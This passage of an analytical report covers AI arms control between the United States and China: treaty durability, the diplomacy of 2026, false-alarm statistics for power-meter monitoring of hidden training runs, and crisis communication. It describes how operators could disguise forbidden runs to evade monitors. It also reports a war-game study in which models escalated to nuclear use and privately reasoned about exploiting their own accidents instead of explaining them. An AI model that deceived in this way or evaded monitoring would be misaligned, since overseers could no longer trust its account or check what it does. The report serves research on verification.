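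Politicians could easily have the same argument about AI. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues studied could miss hidden work equal to about 6 per cent of a chip's full capacity under some assumptions, and more than 100 per cent under others. An opponent of a treaty could quote the higher figure and a supporter the lower one, and both would be quoting the experiment correctly. Negotiators could reduce such disputes by agreeing, before the measurements begin, which assumptions to use and how much hidden computing to tolerate. Gallagher also recommends making more decisions about verification jointly, and designing it to reassure honest parties as well as deter cheats.

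### Agreements that must survive elections

In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, while an executive agreement does not, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, almost always including some from each party. A president who cannot get these votes can make a less formal agreement, but the next president can leave it more easily.

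Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, argues in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026) that political polarisation pushes presidents towards this choice. Myrick distinguishes between parties moving apart on policy and their supporters coming to dislike each other. As both increase, voters care more about getting the policy they prefer than about how a president enters or leaves an agreement, and Congress becomes less able to restrain the president. Other countries then have less reason to trust American promises.

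Part of her evidence is an experiment run before the 2024 election, in which 4,000 Americans read about imaginary crises with a hostile country. Half were told to imagine Kamala Harris as president and half Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a policy if the president was from their own party and disapprove of the same policy if the president was from the other party. The effect was stronger among committed partisans.

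This experiment supports the first part of the argument, that voters may not punish their own party's president for breaking a commitment. But it studied reactions to crises, so it does not show how often polarisation ends treaties. For that, Myrick relies on cases such as the Iran deal. A president can normally use opposition at home as a bargaining tool by telling the other side that Congress will reject a weak agreement. During the Iran talks, however, Senator Tom Cotton wrote openly to Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. President Obama concluded the deal without bipartisan support, and Trump later withdrew from it.

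Support from both parties helps, but it does not guarantee that a treaty will last. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that both Republicans and Democrats supported the earlier nuclear agreements with Moscow, yet the INF Treaty ended in 2019. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the United States from more than 60 international agreements and organisations, including the UN climate treaty, which the Senate had approved. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) describes the law on such withdrawals as a grey zone.

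Congress has tried to close this gap for NATO. In 2023 it prohibited the president from leaving the alliance without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). It could pass a similar law for an AI treaty. If the United States had a one-in-four chance of leaving the treaty in each presidential term, it would have a 24 per cent chance of still being a member after five terms. If the law reduced the risk to 5 per cent per term, that chance would rise to 77 per cent. But a president could formally keep the country in the treaty and still turn inspectors away, as Russia did under New START.

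How much a change of government matters depends on how long the agreement needs to last. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to last for decades, so it would have to survive many elections. An agreement just to give warning of large training runs could be useful even if it lasted only four years, provided both sides learned something from it.

AI might still be an easier subject than Iran. Myrick finds American foreign policy less polarised than that of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and she lists technological competitiveness among the subjects on which both parties often agree. But they agree on wanting to win the competition, which does not help a treaty with China. Congress may find it easier to pass new chip controls than to approve limits on American companies. China has no opposition party that could campaign against a treaty, but Perry World House warns that strongman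 rule could also hinder a treaty or prevent its negotiation.

### Companies whose cooperation matters

A government that signs a missile treaty usually owns the missiles, but an AI treaty would depend on private companies. Daley expects AI laboratories, cloud providers, chipmakers, export control officials and intelligence agencies to carry out much of the work of an agreement, and each has different secrets and incentives.

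A government can legally compel companies to comply, but it has to pass a law first, and it may need the companies' help to understand what is technically possible. Companies can therefore influence what counts as adequate verification. For instance, legislators who heard only from Nvidia's trade association about chip tracking might have concluded that the rules could not work.

Involving companies also has advantages. Perry World House points out that many of the standards and tests for commercial AI are already public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to secret military programmes. Companies can also make commitments that their government has not made. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, have signed an international declaration on AI safety that the United States government has not signed.

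### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

By December 2026, governments had made several promises about AI, but none included a way to check whether the others were keeping them.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it contains | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September 2026 | United States and China | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence | They cannot |
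| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Neither side has explained how |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A group of states and companies | Testing, shutdown mechanisms and shared warnings | Independent testing "where appropriate", but no inspectorate |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | Addressed to all countries | A global framework for AI within a year | Not yet negotiated |
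| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | A new body for international cooperation on AI | Not yet agreed between the rivals |

When the White House announced the results of the September summit, it said the superintelligence dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a shared term, "super intelligence". But Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

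In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). This reverses their positions on nuclear weapons, where Washington wants China to join talks and Beijing refuses. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from an officer reviewing each target for ten minutes to one approving a list of hundreds with a single click.

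Even this limited cooperation is fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts worry new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain relations.

The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, is the most detailed of the new texts. Its signatories intend to develop a common way to evaluate the most advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results. The developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information quickly about serious incidents, but agree only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. The text does not limit training or set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

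Reports differ on who signed the Paris declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

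The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the signatory states together have at most about a tenth. The American companies that signed extend the declaration's reach considerably, but if one of them broke its promises, no signatory government could send inspectors to its American data centres.

The declaration mentions several other initiatives, including the Hiroshima process, commitments from a summit in Seoul, a G7 meeting and an international network for testing AI. Overlapping forums let willing countries make progress without waiting for everyone, but they also let a government or company join whichever is least demanding. Developers may also have to report the same incident in several formats, while a rival outside all the forums reports nothing.

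### The case for starting small

Perry World House doubts that Cold War-style arms control can work for three major nuclear powers, and sees more promise in modest agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Governments have found it relatively easy to reject letting an algorithm launch a nuclear weapon on its own, although they have made no formal commitments. The centre also thinks rapid technical change is less of a problem than people claim, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. This argument is convincing for nuclear command, which changes slowly, but less so for the companies that train leading models, which can use a new one as soon as it is ready.

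Small agreements work best when nobody gains much by breaking them. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, if a state gains 30 from undetected cheating and loses 20 if caught, the chance of detection must be 60 per cent to deter cheating. If the gain falls to 1, a chance of less than 5 per cent is enough. Breaking a promise to warn a rival about a dangerous accident may bring a similarly small gain, since both sides want to avoid a misunderstanding. The gain from a secret training run is very large if it might bring a lasting lead. An informal agreement can therefore be enough for accident warnings, but a limit on training needs verification.

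Some researchers argue that willing countries can create standards without the great powers. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend the method used to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. In 2007 a group of states left a forum where any member could block progress. They agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. In the end 111 states signed the treaty.

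The United States, Russia and China did not sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. Wan and colleagues still consider the treaty worthwhile because it damages the reputation of those who use them. That effect depends on people seeing the evidence. Cluster munitions leave unexploded bombs and injured people, whereas a secret training run may leave nothing for journalists or campaigners to find. A treaty that relies on reputation is therefore better suited to autonomous weapons, which Wan and colleagues had in mind, than to limits on AI training.

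In their wider survey of 128 arms control agreements between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all, so a signature does not guarantee control. Negotiators produced 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Governments that postpone verification at signing may therefore never add it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no inspectorate.

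Putin offered to keep to New START's limits without verification. Such an informal agreement might have discouraged an immediate build-up, but the United States and Russia would each have had to rely on their own intelligence to know whether the other was complying. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, warns that losing shared data and a regular channel for talks encourages governments to plan for the worst case.

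A coalition without the two leading AI powers could still have some influence through the supply chain. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has signed the Paris Call, but Taiwan, home of TSMC, and South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung, have not. If these suppliers agreed to register every chip they made, they would create part of the inventory that a treaty between the United States and China would need. They would have to act before China could supply itself, and they would probably need American support, since American companies design most of the chips and buy many of them.

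## Fast information and the stability of decisions in a dispute

A government that suspects a breach can ask about it privately, accuse the other side publicly, retaliate or leave the agreement. Nuclear rivals learned to give themselves time before choosing. Social media, commercial satellites and AI now shorten that time, so governments sometimes have to choose before anyone has checked whether the suspicion is true.

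### How nuclear rivals bought time

In October 1962 President Kennedy knew about the Soviet missiles in Cuba for six days before he told the public. Several of his advisers at first wanted an air strike, but by the end of the week he had chosen a naval blockade. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in those first days and later dropped them.

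Talking to Moscow was harder because diplomatic messages took hours to encode, send and translate. The Soviet government ended up announcing on the radio that it would withdraw the missiles. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried typed messages instead of speech, which gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think before replying.

Later agreements tried to prevent such misunderstandings. From 1971 each side had to tell the other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. From 1988 each gave at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The confidential commission under START let officials ask about an odd finding without accusing anyone in public.

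The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) calls such steps confidence-building measures and says they generally use transparency, notification and monitoring to reduce the risk of conflict. They work only if the information reaches the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea.

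### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers took about six minutes to contact the radar and satellite stations directly and find that none had detected a missile. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. The story soon reached the newspapers, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter in a private letter.

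On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds.

In both cases the officers had a second source of evidence and a few minutes to consult it. A hotline would have been too slow to help much. AI Frontiers estimates that verifying an incoming strike and weighing a response has traditionally had to fit into roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and says that new manoeuvring missiles, which are detected later, could cut this to less than ten. A six-minute check like the one in 1979 would then take up most of that time.

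A dispute about AI training would rarely be as urgent as a nuclear crisis. A forbidden run usually takes days or weeks, so inspectors could check an alarm against other evidence before anyone made an accusation. The pressure to skip that step would come mainly from publicity, or from a government that was considering sabotage and feared it would soon be too late.

### When accusations become public early

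Under the older procedure, intelligence officers noticed something, experts judged it, and diplomats asked about it privately before a leader decided whether to make it public. Commercial satellite pictures can reverse this order, because anyone can post an image of a large unlisted building with rows of cooling units. Politicians may then have to comment long before inspectors know whether the building contains AI chips.

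Leaders find it harder to retreat from a position they have taken publicly. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz had American adults read about a president's response to an invasion abroad. More disapproved of a president who threatened force and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start. The experiment concerned threats, but a leader who had publicly accused a rival of cheating could face a similar penalty for accepting an innocent explanation.

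*Three Tweets to Midnight*, a 2020 book edited by Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke, examines how social media and false information might affect a crisis between nuclear-armed states. It draws mostly on psychology and past events, because researchers can't run controlled experiments on nuclear crises.

In December 2016 a website published a fake story in which an Israeli minister threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The forgery was crude, and better ones are now easy to make. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online.

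False stories can also spread faster than true ones. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had classified. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The study covers only stories that somebody thought worth checking, so it doesn't show that false stories usually spread faster.

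Fast, open information can also calm a crisis. The Israeli defence ministry denied the invented threat on Twitter, and the matter ended there. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents by phone of an incoming missile. It posted a correction on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send one by phone. When India said in February 2019 that it had destroyed a militant camp in Pakistan, commercial satellite images soon showed buildings still standing there.

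Outsiders can also expose real cheating, as an exile group did when it revealed Iran's plant at Natanz. A government that controls all the evidence can hide a rival's violation when that is convenient, or invent one. Publicly available images help guard against both.

Photographs are less useful for checking claims about AI than claims about missiles or bombed buildings, because they can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips have computed. Correcting a false accusation would require records, repeated computations and perhaps an inspection, all of which take longer than posting the accusation.

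### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. The power-meter tests by Kimpson and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Suppose one site in 1,000 is secretly training a model, and inspectors test 100,000 sites once each. There are far fewer large sites in reality, but the round number makes the proportions easy to see.

| | Five-minute test | Day-long test |
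|---|---|---|
| Share of cheats detected | 96% | 87% |
| Share of honest sites flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cheating sites flagged, out of 100 | 96 | 87 |
| Honest sites flagged, out of 99,900 | 999 | 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 9% | 47% |

The 96 per cent figure is for operators who don't disguise their training, and the 87 per cent figure is for those using the best disguise in the study. The longer test misses more cheats, but it is more trustworthy because it flags so few honest sites.

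The 47 per cent figure is uncertain. In 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden run, the day-long test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.44 per cent, so the chance that an alarm is right could be anywhere from 64 per cent down to 17 per cent.

Repeated testing greatly increases the number of alarms. Five-minute tests at one honest site would raise nearly three false alarms a day. Across 300 such sites, they would raise 864 a day, or one every 100 seconds, which is too many for any government to treat each as a possible breach. The day-long test would raise about 110 false alarms a year across the same sites. If one site in 1,000 cheats, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 does, in which case every alarm is false.

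If a second, independent test with the same error rates as the five-minute one also flags the site, the chance of cheating rises from 9 to 90 per cent. Running the same meter again would not be an independent test, because an innocent job with a rhythm like that of training would set it off both times. As in 1979 and 1983, the second source has to be of a different kind, such as a probe on the chips or a repeat of the declared work.

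How strongly an alarm indicates cheating also depends on what inspectors knew beforehand. If a credible informant had already led them to think cheating was as likely as not, an alarm from the day-long test would make it almost certain, provided they had ruled out innocent work with a similar rhythm. A politician who quotes the test's low false-alarm rate without saying how common cheating is can present an even chance of cheating as proof.

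### AI as a source of speed and error

AI can speed up decisions as well as be the subject of them. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, choose targets and plan operations. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, about one every four minutes. If the strikes had been evenly spaced, three officers on duty at all times could still have spent ten minutes checking each target. Whether anyone checks therefore depends partly on how many people commanders assign to it, and a commander who wants to move faster than the enemy has a reason to choose less checking.

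Scharre and Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon, although work continues on protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to AI, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This argument is strong for launch orders but weaker for the information a leader receives before giving one.

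An incident in spring 2026 shows the danger. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about the cargo, and the chatbot misidentified it. The analyst then used AI to write up the findings in a report that circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake, which one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". Feng writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing the United States, but the account comes from CNN's own sources.

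The chatbot had judged whether a cargo was civilian or part of a weapons programme, and arms control depends on judgements of this kind. When a report is fluent, readers cannot tell from the writing that one line is a guess. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, especially under stress.

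*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a game. In each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the replacement.

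In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by deliberate choice and twice because an accident escalated an already extreme move. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Time pressure made GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It did so in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

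The 95 per cent figure is the share of games that included at least one use of nuclear weapons. Each game contained about 31 choices, so if the choices were independent, a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use at each would be enough to produce that figure. Some headlines misreported it as models choosing nuclear weapons nearly every time.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effects of the two can't be fully separated. No humans played for comparison, and the companies have since released newer models.

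Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models single decisions from 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8 to 23 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

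The models were also inconsistent. Each answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. The language of the prompt can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on one decision in a game where only their own side had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

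These experiments give a reason to distrust a single answer from a model in a crisis, particularly when the question stresses a deadline, though they don't predict what a government would do with AI advice. The accidents in Payne's experiment are also relevant to arms control. The players could make public statements, but the private reasoning of some models included ways to exploit their own accident instead of explaining it. A rival who is told that an action was a mistake therefore has to consider whether the other side is trying to exploit it.

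### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of computer failures showed how quickly people look for a common culprit. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the causes given for the main ones:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
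| 13 November | US air traffic, grounded for over four hours | A malfunction in the aviation agency's network |
| 16 November | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's music and app stores | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

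The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI did not cause its outage. Conspiracy theories spread anyway, and commentators disagreed. On 20 November, Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blamed companies for replacing experienced programmers with AI-written code. The same day, Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, said the week was the worst for major outages in 13 years but that AI cyberattacks were not to blame.

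The suspicion was understandable. The director of national intelligence said that engineers had patched security flaws after an alert about flaws AI had helped to find, and that the NSA's network had then failed to restart properly. Someone had also broken into an unclassified CIA system, according to a person familiar with the incident. So AI played an indirect part in one outage, and a real cyberattack happened at about the same time, but neither fact supports the theory of a single attack carried out by AI or with its help.

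"AI caused it" could mean that a hostile state used AI to attack, that an AI system acted on its own, that AI wrote faulty code, or that people were repairing a flaw AI had found. Each explanation calls for different evidence and a different response. If the outages had come during a dispute with China over hidden training, some politicians would probably have assumed that a hostile state had used AI to attack, while engineers needed days to establish the causes.

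### Ways to slow a dispute down

The United States and China have begun to build a channel for such moments. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that at a meeting in New York on 20 September, a few days before the summit in Washington, American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that the channel and the accompanying dialogue would not limit AI development and have no verification or enforcement. She therefore assesses them as voluntary confidence-building measures, not as arms control.

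This makes the channel easier to create. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that governments increasingly prefer non-binding measures, which in the United States need no approval from Congress. A later president can drop them just as easily.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's automated defences reacted to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the reaction for an attack, the first could use the hotline to explain. But the other country might not answer. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. The China specialist Carla Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed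 on a response, which may take days.

The two governments could reply sooner if they authorised duty officers in advance to send a few standard messages, such as "we are investigating" or "we did not order this". A guilty government could send the same messages, so they would prove little. But the other side would still learn that its question had arrived, and a false denial would harm the government that sent it if inspectors later disproved it.

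Advance notification can prevent some alarms. If an operator announced maintenance on a power meter, or a large batch of rhythmic but permitted work, inspectors would already have an explanation for the unusual readings. They would still have to check it, since a cheating operator could announce harmless work as cover.

A joint technical panel could do this checking. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of rhythms with known harmless causes at each site, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves. For example, the power management on one chip they measured produced its own rhythm. An operator who knew the list could tune a forbidden run to match an entry on it, so the panel would need a second kind of sensor to check signals that match the list. The panel could also agree in advance on how to describe an unexplained alarm, which would leave politicians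 less room to exaggerate or dismiss it.

The most direct remedy is an agreed waiting period before either side makes an accusation public. An expert at the roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists argued that delay can itself calm a nuclear crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slower and more restrained. For AI, a delay also produces evidence. Suppose an informant's report makes it as likely as not that a site is hiding a training run with the disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hardest to detect. If the power meter stays silent, the suspicion weakens:

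| Time without an alarm | Disguised runs the meter would have flagged by then | Remaining chance that the site is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 36% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 20% |
| 1 day | 87% | 12% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first six hours. The largest sites could finish a sizeable forbidden run in that time, so the wait should apply only to accusations and retaliation, not to pausing the suspicious work. A pause is also easier to reverse than a president's televised accusation, because engineers can restart the run.

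A waiting period binds only the governments that agree to it, so journalists, satellite companies and political opponents can still publish whenever they like. The parties could prepare a joint statement for such cases, confirming only that the panel is examining an anomaly. They could also publish regular totals of alarms and their causes. If the public knew that 300 sites produced about a hundred false alarms in an ordinary year, one leaked alarm would be less sensational.

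Delay can also protect a country that is breaking an agreement. American officials privately questioned Russia in 2013 about a missile they believed broke the INF Treaty, and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia kept denying this, and by 2017 American officials said it had deployed the missile. A waiting period in an AI dispute would therefore need a fixed limit of hours or days, after which either side could publish the evidence and the panel's findings.
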